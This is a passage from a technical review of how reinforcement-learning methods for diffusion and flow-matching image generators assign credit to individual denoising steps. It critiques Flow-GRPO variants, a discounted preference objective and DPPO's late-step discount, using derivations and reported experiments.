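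However, to first order the spread is $s_k\|g_k\|$, the injected noise times the step influence, and the noise also changes from step to step. With ten equal steps and $a=0.7$, the noise $s_k$ falls from 0.66 in step 1 to 0.11 in step 8, a factor of six. On the shifted grid described earlier, it falls from 0.74 to 0.26, a factor of about three. The spread would shrink by these factors even if all steps had the same influence.

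He and colleagues plot the noise level beside the spread and report a "striking correspondence", which they take as a reason to use noise as a proxy for a step's importance. But if the two curves were exactly proportional, every step would have the same influence per unit of noise. A strong correlation can't show whether they are proportional, because any two curves that fall steadily will correlate. The spread falls to nearly zero, which seems steeper than the noise level's fall by a factor of three or six, so early steps probably still have more influence per unit of noise, at least for PickScore.

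The first-order formula is also least reliable at early steps, where the noise is large. For Gaussian noise and any smooth reward, the spread is at most $s_k$ times the root-mean-square length of $g_k$ (the Gaussian Poincaré inequality). Dividing the spread by $s_k$ therefore gives a lower bound on influence, and this bound is probably loosest at early steps.

### A case that can be solved exactly

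A simple model shows how noise and influence can pull in different directions. Suppose each coordinate of the finished images varies independently, as a Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$. The deterministic sampler then only rescales each coordinate, and a small disturbance at flow time $t$ reaches the finished image multiplied by

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2\tau^2+t^2}}.$$

Here, one coordinate with $\tau=3$ represents broad layout, and another with $\tau=0.3$ represents fine texture. Natural images vary much more at coarse scales. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* uses this to explain why layout appears first. At spatial frequency $f$, the signal-to-noise ratio is $((1-t)/t)^2 f^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha>0$, so low frequencies emerge from the noise before high ones. The table shows the result of injecting noise at one of ten equal steps, with $a=0.7$ and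 a reward equal to the coordinate's final value.

| Step starts at $t$ | Noise injected | Influence, layout | Spread, layout | Influence, texture | Spread, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.07 |

For layout, the spread falls 27-fold, with a factor of nine coming from the noise and a factor of three from influence. For texture, the spread still falls more than threefold, even though influence rises. The spread can therefore peak early even when late steps have more influence on the reward.

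*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* gives a heuristic argument that a disturbance of a given size affects the finished image more at early steps. It estimates the squared size of the derivative of the finished image with respect to $x_t$ as about $1+ct$, with $c$ positive. The argument bounds how quickly the network's velocity changes with its input, but this bound doesn't determine the sign of $c$. In the example, the claim holds for layout but not for texture.

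### When later steps are random too

In ordinary Flow-GRPO training, the sampler adds noise at nearly every step. These noisy steps also remove extra noise, and this takes out part of any earlier disturbance because the sampler can't fully separate the disturbance from noise.

In the limit of very short steps, random later steps in the example reduce the influence of the step at $t=0.9$ from 3.0 to about 2.6 for layout, and from 0.37 to about 0.20 for texture. The last step keeps its full influence because nothing follows it. One family of discounts favours late steps because early steps lose influence in this way.

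When the reward is not linear, the effect of an early change on the reward also depends on the random draws at later steps. The same change may raise the reward under one set of draws and lower it under another, and the policy gradient depends on the average over them. The single-step experiment instead measures the effect under one deterministic continuation, which is close to how people use the finished model but not how the model generates its training images.

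### Reward gained from one step to the next

Several methods published in 2026 estimate the contribution of each step along a fully random path. They complete the partly denoised image deterministically before and after the step, score both results, and subtract:

$$\Delta R_t=R\big(\text{complete}(x_{t-\Delta t})\big)-R\big(\text{complete}(x_t)\big).$$

The gains of all steps add up to the final reward minus the reward of the image generated fully deterministically from the same starting noise. If each completion's score equalled the average final reward from that point, each gain would be that step's own advantage, which *DIA* uses in place of the shared return.

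*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* argues that a deterministic completion can stand in for this average because both samplers produce the same distribution at every noise level. This doesn't follow, because two samplers can produce the same distributions and still lead, on average, to different images from the same noisy starting point.

There is also evidence against the assumption. If the completions measured the average over future outcomes, the gains at each step would average zero, because such an average can't drift in a predictable direction. In *DenseGRPO*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed the gains at Flow-GRPO's usual noise level of 0.7 and found that nearly all samples lost reward at late steps. They attribute the losses to excessive noise and adjust the noise strength separately for each step. Their result is compatible with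 the near-zero late spread that He and colleagues measured, because a loss common to all images in a group lowers their mean score without changing their spread.

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the method in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, completes each partly denoised image in five deterministic substeps. On 256 GenEval prompts scored with PickScore, the mean absolute gain was largest at early steps and shrank towards the end. The noise schedule would again produce part of this pattern, since a typical gain is roughly proportional to $s_k\|g_k\|$. Using only five substeps probably adds to it, because they cover almost the whole path from an early image but only a short stretch from a late one. The completed image should therefore improve from step to step whatever the random draws.

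Stepwise-Flow-GRPO turns gains into advantages by subtracting one mean and dividing by one standard deviation, both taken over all steps and images, so gains at early steps stay larger than those at later steps. Normalising each step separately reached a similar final reward but took longer. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO learned faster per update than Flow-GRPO in all four settings and ended with a higher reward in three. The extra completions made generation take 1.8 to 3.8 times as long, depending on the reward model, but total training time still fell by 20–40%.

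GenEval serves as a gold score for the models trained on PickScore. The stepwise method scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68 with classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the effect of the prompt. Without guidance, both scored 0.60. In a longer run trained on GenEval itself, the stepwise method reached 0.87, against a quoted 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. That comparison favors the stepwise method, since Flow-GRPO has reached 0.95 with enough training.

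TurningPoint-GRPO, the method in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, runs all the remaining steps in each completion, so the two completed images differ only in what happened at the step in question. It makes an exception for turning points, where the reward had been moving against the overall trend of the path and now starts to move with it. Such a step receives the whole remaining change,

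$$r_t^{\text{agg}}=R(x_0)-R\big(\text{complete}(x_t)\big),$$

as credit for its delayed effects. This is the ordinary final reward minus a baseline, which would be harmless if every step used it. But the method picks the steps after seeing how the path ended, so some of the credit may reward luck in later draws. Turning points stayed about equally common throughout training, at roughly four to six in a batch of 36 samples.

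The method has two variants, and the stricter one excludes turning points whose later steps undo part of the gain. Compared with a rerun of Flow-GRPO, the stricter variant raised PickScore from 24.02 to 24.67, GenEval from 0.967 to 0.973 and text-rendering accuracy from 0.958 to 0.965. DeQA, a gold score for image quality, rose slightly in all three tasks. The looser variant raised text-rendering accuracy further, to 0.972, but its DeQA score fell from 3.46 to 3.25.

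The same experiments also test He and colleagues' single-step branching as a training method, without its loss weights. Branching beat Flow-GRPO on all three proxy scores but lowered DeQA each time, most in text rendering, where it fell from 3.46 to 2.76. As shown earlier, comparing images that differ at only one step makes the expected gradient follow the native weight, which gives more weight to late steps. This may have contributed to the drop in quality but can't fully explain it, because TurningPoint-GRPO also normalises each step separately and mostly avoids the drop.

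### Similarity gained from one step to the next

Completing and scoring an image at every step is expensive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Credit the Right Steps*, use only the partly denoised images that training already produces. They take the cosine similarity between each of these and the finished image, and measure how much it rises in one step:

$$S_t=\frac{x_t\cdot x_0}{\|x_t\|\,\|x_0\|},\qquad \Delta S_t=S_{t-\Delta t}-S_t.$$

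Negative values are replaced with zero, a small constant is added, and each result is divided by the total over all steps. The resulting weights multiply the shared advantage, with a floor of 0.5 so that every step still takes part in training. The earlier *CoCA* (2025) divides the final reward among steps according to a similar measure, averaged over windows of several steps to reduce fluctuations. It also gives a bound showing that a step can affect the reward appreciably only if it changes the latent image enough.

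Similarity gain measures how much closer a step brings the sample to the final image. It does not measure the step's influence, which is how the final image would have changed if the step had drawn different noise. A fully deterministic step can have a large similarity gain even though it involves no random choice that training could reward or punish.

The noise schedule also largely fixes the gain in advance. Treat $x_t$ as the straight-line mixture $(1-t)x_0+tx_1$, with an image and noise of equal length and nearly at right angles, as random vectors in many dimensions are. Then

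$$S_t\approx\frac{1-t}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2+t^2}},$$

and neither the prompt nor the reward appears. With ten equal steps, the gain peaks at 0.16 in the fourth step and falls to 0.006 in the last. On the shifted grid, however, the first step gains only 0.04 and the peak of 0.19 comes in the eighth. The measure can thus favour earlier or later steps depending on how the sampler spaces them.

Li and colleagues defend similarity gain by comparing it with reward gain on 511 paths. The correlation was 0.91, and the two curves peaked an average of 0.74 steps apart, out of 16 steps. But they decoded the partly denoised images without completing them first. Removing noise makes such an image more similar to the finished one, and also makes it score higher with a reward model. A high correlation is therefore expected, and is weak evidence about whether a different draw at that step would have changed the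 outcome.

Li and colleagues trained FLUX on rewards for prompt alignment, human preference and aesthetics, and tested their step weights without the reward rebalancing that their method also uses. The weights alone improved scores on two rewards that were not used in training. On ImageReward, the weighted model scored 1.26, against 1.02 for DanceGRPO and 1.10 for the untrained model. On PickScore, it scored 22.87, against 22.70 for DanceGRPO and 22.66 for the untrained model. DanceGRPO had a much higher aesthetic score, 6.89 against 6.33, so the weighted model may have kept its other qualities partly because it was optimized less strongly for aesthetics. The experiments do not compare the weights with one fixed curve of the same average shape, so they do not show whether computing the weights separately for each image helps.

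### Influence depends on the reward

PickScore appears in most of these measurements, and another reward could give a different profile. Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, therefore estimate a separate curve for each reward. They take images from a stronger generator, add noise up to a chosen level, let the model under training finish each one several times, and average the reward. Little noise preserves most of the stronger generator's advantage, and pure noise destroys all of it. With $\bar\mu_t$ for the average at noise level $t$, the credit of a step in their training runs is

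$$\Delta D_t=\log\bar\mu_{t-\Delta t}-\log\bar\mu_t,$$

with negative estimates set to zero. It shows at which noise levels the model can no longer spoil the qualities that a given reward measures. Chen and colleagues argue that prompt alignment and object counts become decidable once a coarse layout exists, whereas aesthetics and local detail remain open until the image is nearly clean.

They then give each reward more weight at the steps where its credit is high, but keep the total weight of every step equal. Their results therefore support matching rewards to steps, but don't show whether early steps as a whole should get more weight. In two settings with four rewards each, the method improved every held-out score. It also improved the training rewards in one setting and matched them in the other.

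### High influence where the native weight is low

Under a shared advantage, as shown earlier, the expected gradient at each step already grows in proportion to that step's influence on the reward. So if early steps have more influence, the fact that they have the lowest native weights in Flow-GRPO's schedule doesn't mean that the objective gives them too little credit. Methods that normalise each step separately would give them too little credit, because the expected gradient then follows the native weight instead.

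Under a shared advantage, the share of the reward variance that comes from a step affects how precisely its gradient can be estimated. Let $q_k=(s_k\|g_k\|/S)^2$ be step $k$'s share of the variance within a group. Along the direction of $g_k$, the signal in $A\epsilon_k$ is $\sqrt{q_k}$ and the scatter of a single sample is about 1. If a step is responsible for 1% of the variance, around 100 images must be averaged before the scatter falls to the size of the signal. With a group of 24, the signal is only about half the scatter. The spread in the single-step experiment, $s_k\|g_k\|$, is thus a good guide to how precisely a batch can estimate each step's gradient, and so to which steps a variance-reducing weight should shrink, although it is a poor measure of influence.

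Even when early steps have a large influence, training may still need the later ones. TurningPoint-GRPO performed better when noise and training were restricted to a window of eight of the ten steps, which fits the finding that the last one or two hardly matter. Its performance dropped sharply with a window of only four steps.

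## A discounted preference objective that favours early steps

If early steps determine more of what people like in an image, a preference objective could give them more weight. In *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024) do this with a discount factor γ. The first denoising step from pure noise has weight 1, the second γ, the third γ², and so on, so the last steps count least. Like D3PO, their method stores the denoising paths that the model followed. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they estimate that a path takes about twice as much memory as the finished image.

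### The premises

The derivation assumes that each step of a path has a hidden reward $r(s_k,x_{k+1})$ between 0 and 1. Here $s_k$ is the state before step $k$ (the noisy image, the step number and the prompt) and $x_{k+1}$ is the next image. The quality of a path $\tau$ with $T$ steps is the discounted sum

$$e(\tau)=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\,r(s_k,x_{k+1}),$$

and people choose between two images according to the Bradley–Terry model, with $e$ as the reward.

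Yang, Chen and Zhou justify the discount by arguing that viewers first check an image's shapes and whether they match the prompt, and only then look at the details. Early steps fix the outline, so they should matter more to the viewer's preference. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) makes a related argument that a preference between finished images mostly reflects layout and composition, and so is a poor label for late steps.

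However, the order in which people notice things need not match how much they care about them. An image with a perfect layout can still lose a comparison because of a mangled hand. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) makes nearly the opposite choice, running the noisiest steps with the ordinary sampler and collecting preferences only at later ones. Even if early steps do matter more, the argument doesn't imply that importance falls by the same factor at every step, a geometric form that comes from reinforcement learning. Yang, Chen and Zhou also never estimate the hidden reward, whereas Deng and colleagues compute each step's gain from completed images.

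### From hidden rewards to a loss

At each state, the ideal model should earn a high hidden reward without moving far from the pretrained model $p_{\text{ref}}$. With $C$ for the strength of the KL penalty, it maximises

$$\mathbb E_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r(s,x')\big]-C\,\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The solution has the same form as in DPO, but applies to one step:

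$$p^*(x'\mid s)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x'\mid s)\,e^{r(s,x')/C}}{Z(s)},\qquad r(s,x')=C\log\frac{p^*(x'\mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x'\mid s)}+C\log Z(s).$$

$Z(s)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Write $\ell_k$ for the log-ratio of step $k$ against the pretrained model, and mark the preferred path with $w$ and the other with $l$. Substituting the reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that people choose the preferred image:

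$$\text{sigmoid}\Big(C\sum_k\gamma^k(\ell_k^w-\ell_k^l)+C\sum_k\gamma^k\big(\log Z(s_k^w)-\log Z(s_k^l)\big)\Big).$$

In ordinary DPO, the constant depends only on the prompt and cancels. Here it depends on the noisy image at each step, and the two paths pass through different noisy images, so the second sum remains. Nobody can compute this sum, because $Z(s)$ is an average over all possible next images.

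### Removing the normalising constants

If the second sum is positive or zero, leaving it out can only lower the probability. What remains is then a lower bound, and training can maximise the bound instead. Yang, Chen and Zhou argue that one can always arrange for the sum to have this sign. Adding any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state to the hidden reward multiplies $Z(s)$ by $e^{\Phi(s)/C}$ but leaves $p^*$ unchanged, because every possible next image gains the same amount. So they choose a $\Phi$ that is large enough along the preferred path:

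$$\sum_k\gamma^k\big(\Phi(s_k^w)-\Phi(s_k^l)\big)\ \ge\ \Big(1+\frac1C\Big)\sum_k\gamma^k.$$

The proof uses the inequality $e^x\le1+x+x^2$ with $x=r/C$. This inequality holds up to $x\approx1.79$ and $r$ is at most 1, so the proof requires $C\ge0.56$. A simpler bound gives the same conclusion for any positive $C$: since $r\le1$, the average of $e^{r/C}$ is at most $e^{1/C}$.

The more serious difficulty is that adding $\Phi$ changes the predicted preferences, even though it doesn't change the ideal model. The $\Phi$ used in the proof depends on which image won, and it raises the winner's total relative to the loser's by at least $(1+1/C)\sum_k\gamma^k$. This is about 20 in the single-prompt experiments below, so the winner is almost certain to be preferred under the altered reward. We therefore learn little about how people actually choose from a lower bound on that probability.

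Setting $\Phi(s)=-C\log Z(s)$ gives the same loss more cleanly. It makes every constant equal to 1, so the second sum vanishes and the bound becomes exact. This choice assumes that people judge each step by how it compares with what the pretrained model would typically do from the same noisy image, and that they give no credit for having reached a promising noisy image.

This resembles an advantage, and *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) derives a step-level preference loss from advantages. It writes the reward of the finished image as the value of the starting state plus the sum of the advantages of all steps. The values of the intermediate states cancel, and the starting values would cancel too if both images began from the same noise. Every step has weight 1 in that sum. A discount therefore doesn't follow from splitting the final reward among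 steps, and has to be justified by the claim about how people judge images.

### Where the discount enters

γ does not appear in $p^*$. In most reinforcement learning it would, because an action also earns credit for the discounted rewards that follow it. Yang, Chen and Zhou simplify the problem by taking the noisy images from an older version of the model. The distribution of those images does depend on γ, but it multiplies the reward and the penalty equally at each state and drops out of the solution. A step's effect on later steps drops out as well, so the ideal model looks only at the hidden reward of the step it is taking.

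If the hidden rewards were known, every γ would therefore lead to the same ideal model. The choice of γ matters because training has to infer the rewards from comparisons, and γ determines which steps get the credit for a win.

This has an odd consequence. Suppose people actually weigh all steps equally, and the discounted loss fits their choices perfectly. With the constants equal to 1, the fitted term $C\gamma^k\ell_k$ must equal $r_k$, so

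$$\ell_k=\frac{r_k}{C\gamma^k}.$$

The model would then change late steps more than early ones. With 50 steps and a γ of 0.9, the last step would change 175 times as much as the first. A small weight inside the sigmoid weakens both the effect of the preference and the pull towards the pretrained model. Kang and colleagues warn that in their own scheme, too small a weight on late steps can make the model degenerate for this reason. The discount therefore favours early steps at the start of training, but may not at the optimum.

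With γ = 1, the log-ratios of the steps add up to the log-ratio of the whole path, since the starting noise is equally likely under both models. The loss is then ordinary DPO on whole paths, which Yang, Chen and Zhou call trajectory-level reward and use as their main baseline.

### Sampling steps instead of weighting them

In practice the method does not add up all the terms. It draws a few steps, with step $k$ drawn in proportion to $\gamma^k$, and averages their log-ratio differences:

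$$-\log\,\text{sigmoid}\Big(C\;\mathbb E_{k\sim\gamma^k}\big[\ell_k^w-\ell_k^l\big]\Big).$$

The single-prompt experiments draw three steps at a time, and the multiple-prompt experiments draw one. Late steps are rarely drawn, but they count in full when they are. For 50 steps, the probabilities are as follows.

| γ | First ten steps | Middle thirty | Last ten | First step relative to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
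| 0.8 | 89% | 11% | 0.01% | 56,000 |
| 0.9 | 65% | 34% | 1% | 175 |
| 0.95 | 43% | 51% | 6% | 12 |
| 0.99 | 24% | 60% | 16% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1 |

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a discount raises the probability of sampling early steps as well as lowering it for late ones. At γ = 0.9, the first 16 of the 50 steps are sampled more often than under uniform sampling, and the other 34 less often.

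The $C$ in this formula also absorbs the sum of the discounts, which is 9.9 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 1. If the code uses the same $C$ for both values of γ, the KL penalty in the original problem is five times weaker without the discount.

Drawing a single step also means that the sigmoid applies to that step alone. Each step has its own loss, whose minimum doesn't depend on how often the step is drawn, so the odd amplification of late steps disappears. Like any other step weight, γ then sets how fast the model learns each step and which steps' gradients dominate when they conflict.

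### The loss at the published settings

For stability, Yang, Chen and Zhou clip every log-ratio to within 0.0001 of zero in the single-prompt experiments, where $C$ is 10, and to within 0.0005 in the others, where $C$ is 12.5. The number inside the sigmoid therefore never exceeds 0.002 in the single-prompt experiments and 0.0125 in the others.

Over such a small range the sigmoid is almost a straight line. In DPO, the gradient normally shrinks as the model learns to tell the two images apart, because a factor that starts at 0.5 falls towards zero. Here this factor stays between 0.497 and 0.503. The gradient of an unclipped term is then very nearly

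$$-\frac C2\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\text{winning step})-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\text{losing step})\big),$$

which is the policy gradient for a reward of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, with its sign reversed because training minimises the loss. So the method works much like discounted policy-gradient training, apart from its use of older samples without importance ratios. Clipping, rather than the sigmoid, keeps the model close to the pretrained one, since an ordinary clamp removes the gradient of any log-ratio outside the range.

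This may explain why $C$ hardly affects the results. With γ = 0.9, values of $C$ from 7.5 to 20 gave scores between 29.79 and 30.09 on HPSv2, the preference model used for training. When the loss is nearly linear, $C$ only rescales the gradient, and the AdamW optimiser largely cancels such rescaling. For the same reason, the fivefold difference in the KL penalty probably had little effect on the comparison between γ = 0.9 and γ = 1.

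The paper's gradient formula contains an extra factor, the pretrained model's probability of the step, which Yang, Chen and Zhou interpret as a safeguard against unrealistic images. This factor is a mistake, because the pretrained model is fixed and its term in the log-ratio has zero gradient.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

All the training preferences came from scoring models. For each prompt, the diffusion model made five images, and the image with the higher score won each comparison. Training alternated between generating a batch of paths and learning from it. It updated only small adapter matrices added to the network (LoRA).

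The first experiments trained on one prompt at a time, using ImageReward to score the images. They used the four prompts from DPOK, an earlier policy-gradient method with a KL penalty: "A green colored rabbit", "Four wolves in the park", "A cat and a dog" and "A dog on the moon". Each run used 20,000 images, the same number as DPOK, but collected them in four stages instead of continuously. The discounted method scored higher than both DPOK and the γ = 1 version on ImageReward and on an aesthetic quality predictor that wasn't used in training. The comparison with the γ = 1 version is more informative, because DPOK differs from the discounted method in much more than the discount.

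In a larger experiment, Yang, Chen and Zhou trained a model on the HPSv2 prompt collection, with HPSv2 as the judge. Training used 100,000 paths over ten stages, and they tested the model on 3,200 other prompts.

| Model | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.12 | 5.62 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 27.86 | – |
| Trained with γ = 1 | 29.04 | 5.94 |
| Trained with γ = 0.9 | 30.09 | 6.31 |

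Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 scored highest among the models that the HPSv2 developers had tested. Preference training without a discount raised the HPSv2 score by 1.92 points, and the discount added another 1.05. The discount helped in all four styles of test prompt, most for paintings (1.18) and least for photographs (0.77).

Twenty people also compared images for 200 of the test prompts, without knowing which model had made each image. They preferred the discounted model to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 76.8% of comparisons, to Dreamlike Photoreal in 68.3% and to the γ = 1 version in 65.1%. The last result is the best evidence that the benefit of discounting extends beyond the training score.

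On the rabbit prompt and in the large experiment, training progressed faster at γ = 0.9 and 0.95 than at 0.99 or 1, and 0.99 still improved on 1. But the smallest γ was not always the best. In the large experiment, 0.95 finished slightly ahead of 0.9. On the rabbit prompt, the model learned fastest with γ = 0.8 for the first fifth of training, but training then became less stable and the model finished below the one trained with 0.9, though still above the one trained with 1. Yang, Chen and Zhou suggest that training with a very small γ overfits the early steps and neglects the late ones that produce detail.

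Yang, Chen and Zhou also looked at the network's predictions of the finished image partway through generation. With the discount, a rabbit was recognisable by the third to fifth of 50 steps, while the baselines' predictions still looked more like a mouse, and the picture was fairly complete by step 11. For the dog on the moon, the right shape appeared at about step 11. They take this as confirmation that the model settles the content earlier, leaving more steps for detail.

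A loss of variety could have the same effect. At high noise, the network's prediction is roughly an average of all the images it might still produce. If training on a single prompt makes the model draw nearly the same rabbit every time, that average becomes sharper and the rabbit appears sooner. The comparison would need a measure of diversity to distinguish better planning from less variety.

### Early emphasis or late damping

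The native weight already makes the terms differ in size before the discount multiplies them. The model may therefore have improved because it learned more from early steps, or because the discount suppressed a few late steps with large and noisy gradients.

Under the native-weight formula for the original diffusion sampler, the weights are similar for most of the path and become much larger near the end. With the standard noise schedule of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50 evenly spaced steps, the weight is 0.51 at the first step, falls to 0.38 near the middle, and rises to 0.57 at the 45th step, 1.0 at the 48th and 3.3 at the 49th. The 50th step adds little or no noise, and its weight depends on how the code handles it.

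Suppose the network's noise prediction is equally sensitive to its parameters at every step, and the 50th step is left out. Under uniform sampling, the 49th step then accounts for about half of the average squared gradient. With γ = 0.9, its share is about 3%, and the average squared gradient is half as large. A discount could therefore make training much steadier even if early steps had no special importance.

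Clipping complicates this account because steps with a large native weight also have log-ratios that leave the permitted range soonest, after which they contribute no gradient. Uniform sampling would then waste some of its draws on clipped steps. A discount would speed up training by avoiding them, which is again a benefit of drawing fewer late steps.

Comparing γ values can't show which explanation is right, because a smaller γ strengthens both effects. The result for γ = 0.99 is hard to explain either way, because this value raises the share of the first ten steps only from 20% to 24% and makes the 49th step about a fifth less frequent. Part of that gain may come from chance differences between training runs.

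Yang, Chen and Zhou did not try two controls that could separate the effect of emphasising early steps from that of damping large gradients. The first samples uniformly but leaves out the last five steps, which removes the largest gradients and raises the share of the first ten steps only to 22%. If it performed as well as γ = 0.9, damping would be the main cause of the discount's benefit. The second keeps the discount but divides each step's gradient by its native weight, to test whether early emphasis helps once gradient sizes are equal.

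Work on language models gives some support for emphasising early steps. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) applies a similar decay to tokens in DPO, so that earlier ones count more, and reports better results than plain DPO on a range of benchmarks and models. Tokens have no noise schedule, so the gain can't come from damping the effects of one. But the result may not carry over to diffusion models, because a language model doesn't revise the tokens it has already written, whereas every denoising step revises the whole image.

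### What the experiments show about overoptimisation

Yang, Chen and Zhou provide only indirect evidence on overoptimisation, which they did not set out to study. In the large experiment, HPSv2 is the proxy score, and the aesthetic score and human judgements serve as gold scores. The discounted model does better on all three at the end of training, so the discount did not merely help the model exploit HPSv2 at the expense of the other two.

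It doesn't show that the discount delays overoptimisation. That would require gold scores throughout training, or a comparison of models with equal proxy scores, but the training curves track only the proxy. The discounted model gained 0.23 aesthetic points for each point of HPSv2, compared with 0.17 for the γ = 1 model, which is encouraging. But both models could lie on the same curve, with the discounted model further along it. The late problem at γ = 0.8 is also different from overoptimisation, because the proxy score itself did worse.

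The single-prompt runs included the reward and the wolves prompt that Black and colleagues were using when they saw the aesthetic score begin to fall within 25,000 queries. But the runs stopped at 20,000 images, so their higher aesthetic scores may mean either that the discount prevented the decline or that training ended too early for it to appear.

The aesthetic predictor would also fail to detect many kinds of damage. None of the numerical measures covers diversity, and a model can collapse into a single style without lowering its quality scores, as happened in Flow-GRPO's training on PickScore.

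*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) offers more direct evidence, though from a different method. It trains by passing the gradient of a reward model back into the diffusion model, and discounts late steps. Its experiments compared training on different stretches of the path without the discount, and people judged images for 200 prompts. Training only on late steps markedly increased reward hacking, probably because PickScore gives smooth images higher scores. Training on the whole path still produced a considerable amount. Removing the discount from the full method led to oversaturated colours and unnatural textures. These results favour discounting late steps in this method, because the model learns to exploit the reward there. However, a reward gradient specifies exactly which pixels to change, whereas a preference label only identifies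 the winning image, so late steps may carry less risk of reward hacking in preference training.

### Later tests of the discount

In their survey, Liu, Shao and colleagues list discounting among the methods that improve alignment by dropping the assumption that a preference holds equally at every step. Two later comparisons, which apply the discount to Diffusion-DPO or a similar loss on re-noised images, are less favourable to discounting.

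Kang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on human choices from Pick-a-Pic v2 and measured how often the trained model's images beat the original's according to five scoring models. Sampling steps with a discount of γ = 0.9 lowered the average win rate from 69.4% to 67.8%. The win rate fell from 72.0% to 65.6% on HPSv2 but rose from 64.4% to 70.4% on aesthetic quality. When they also updated the reference model during training, the discount barely changed the average, which was 76.8% without it and 77.0% with it.

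Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation*, used the discounted loss as a baseline for their own method, which favours the middle of the path. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, discounting scored slightly better than uniform weights on HPS, slightly worse on PickScore, and almost the same on CLIP, a measure of how well an image matches its prompt. On the larger SDXL model, it scored worse than uniform weights on all three, and on HPS and PickScore it scored below the model without preference training. The differences are small compared with the variation between images, and developers of a rival method have little reason to tune a baseline carefully.

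The number of steps may also matter. Yang, Chen and Zhou discount over 50 steps, whereas losses on re-noised images are usually computed at levels sampled from 1,000 noise levels. A γ of 0.9 per level would put more than 99% of the weight on the noisiest 5% of levels, where the image is almost pure noise. Spreading the weight as in the original experiments would require a γ of about 0.995.

These comparisons also use different data from the original, because they train on re-noised images. Yang, Chen and Zhou train on paths newly sampled from the model and know exactly which noise each step added. The noise in a re-noised image had no part in producing the picture people judged, so the link between an early step and their judgement is weaker. The poor results therefore count against using the discount with re-noised images, but they do not test the original finding. Repeating the large experiment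 exactly would also require the HPSv2 training prompts, which Yang, Chen and Zhou obtained from the benchmark's developers by email.

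## Discounts that favour late steps

Other researchers discount in the opposite direction, so that the last denoising step counts in full and the first counts least. The practice comes from robotics. A diffusion policy is a diffusion model that controls a robot. Given the robot's observations, it denoises a random vector into an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO; Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) uses PPO to improve diffusion policies that have learned from demonstrations.

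### A discount for robot controllers

A robot produces many chunks in the course of one task, and each chunk takes several denoising steps. Let $k$ be the number of denoising steps that remain after the current one, so that $k=0$ at the last step. Let $R$ be the total reward that the robot collects from state $s$ onwards, and $V(s)$ a learned estimate of its average. DPPO gives the step the advantage

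$$\hat A_k=\gamma^k\big(R-V(s)\big).$$

Without the factor $\gamma^k$, all the steps behind a chunk would share one advantage, as in Flow-GRPO.

The formula has the same form as ordinary discounting, which shrinks a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. The exact gradient of a discounted objective also multiplies each step's term by $\gamma^j$, where $j$ is the number of steps already taken. For a chunk made in $K$ steps, $j+k$ always equals $K-1$, so the product of the two factors is $\gamma^{K-1}$ at every step and the discount favours none of them. Practical reinforcement learning usually leaves out $\gamma^j$. The preference for late steps comes from this omission, so it is a choice of weights and needs its own justification.

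Ren and colleagues tried four values of γ on two simulated walking tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and two robot-arm tasks, Can (putting a drink can in a bin) and Square (fitting a square nut over a rod). On the walking tasks, training was fastest with γ = 0.8, and 0.5 slowed it. On Can, the value made no noticeable difference, and on Square, 0.5 did slightly better than the rest. The small advantage on Square may be chance, because the arm results average three runs per setting, compared with five for walking.

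Most of their main experiments use a γ of 0.99 and train only the last ten of 20 denoising steps. Over ten steps, the discounts give the following weights.

| γ | First trained step relative to last | Share of the last five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 51% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

A discount factor of 0.99 weights the steps almost equally, so DPPO favours late steps mainly by leaving the first ten untrained. Ren and colleagues describe discounting as a soft version of this cut-off. Training ten steps was the most efficient overall, while training only three could slow learning and lower the final success rate. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of trained steps, so the cut-off also saves memory.

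In the Avoid task, more of the early steps mattered. A robot arm has to cross a table of obstacles, and the demonstrations contain two routes, only one of which earns a reward. Training the last 15 steps or all 20 worked best. With the last ten, DPPO did about as well as a policy that draws its actions from a single Gaussian, and with fewer it did worse. Choosing a route is a coarse decision, like the layout of a picture, and the policy may already have made it by the last ten steps.

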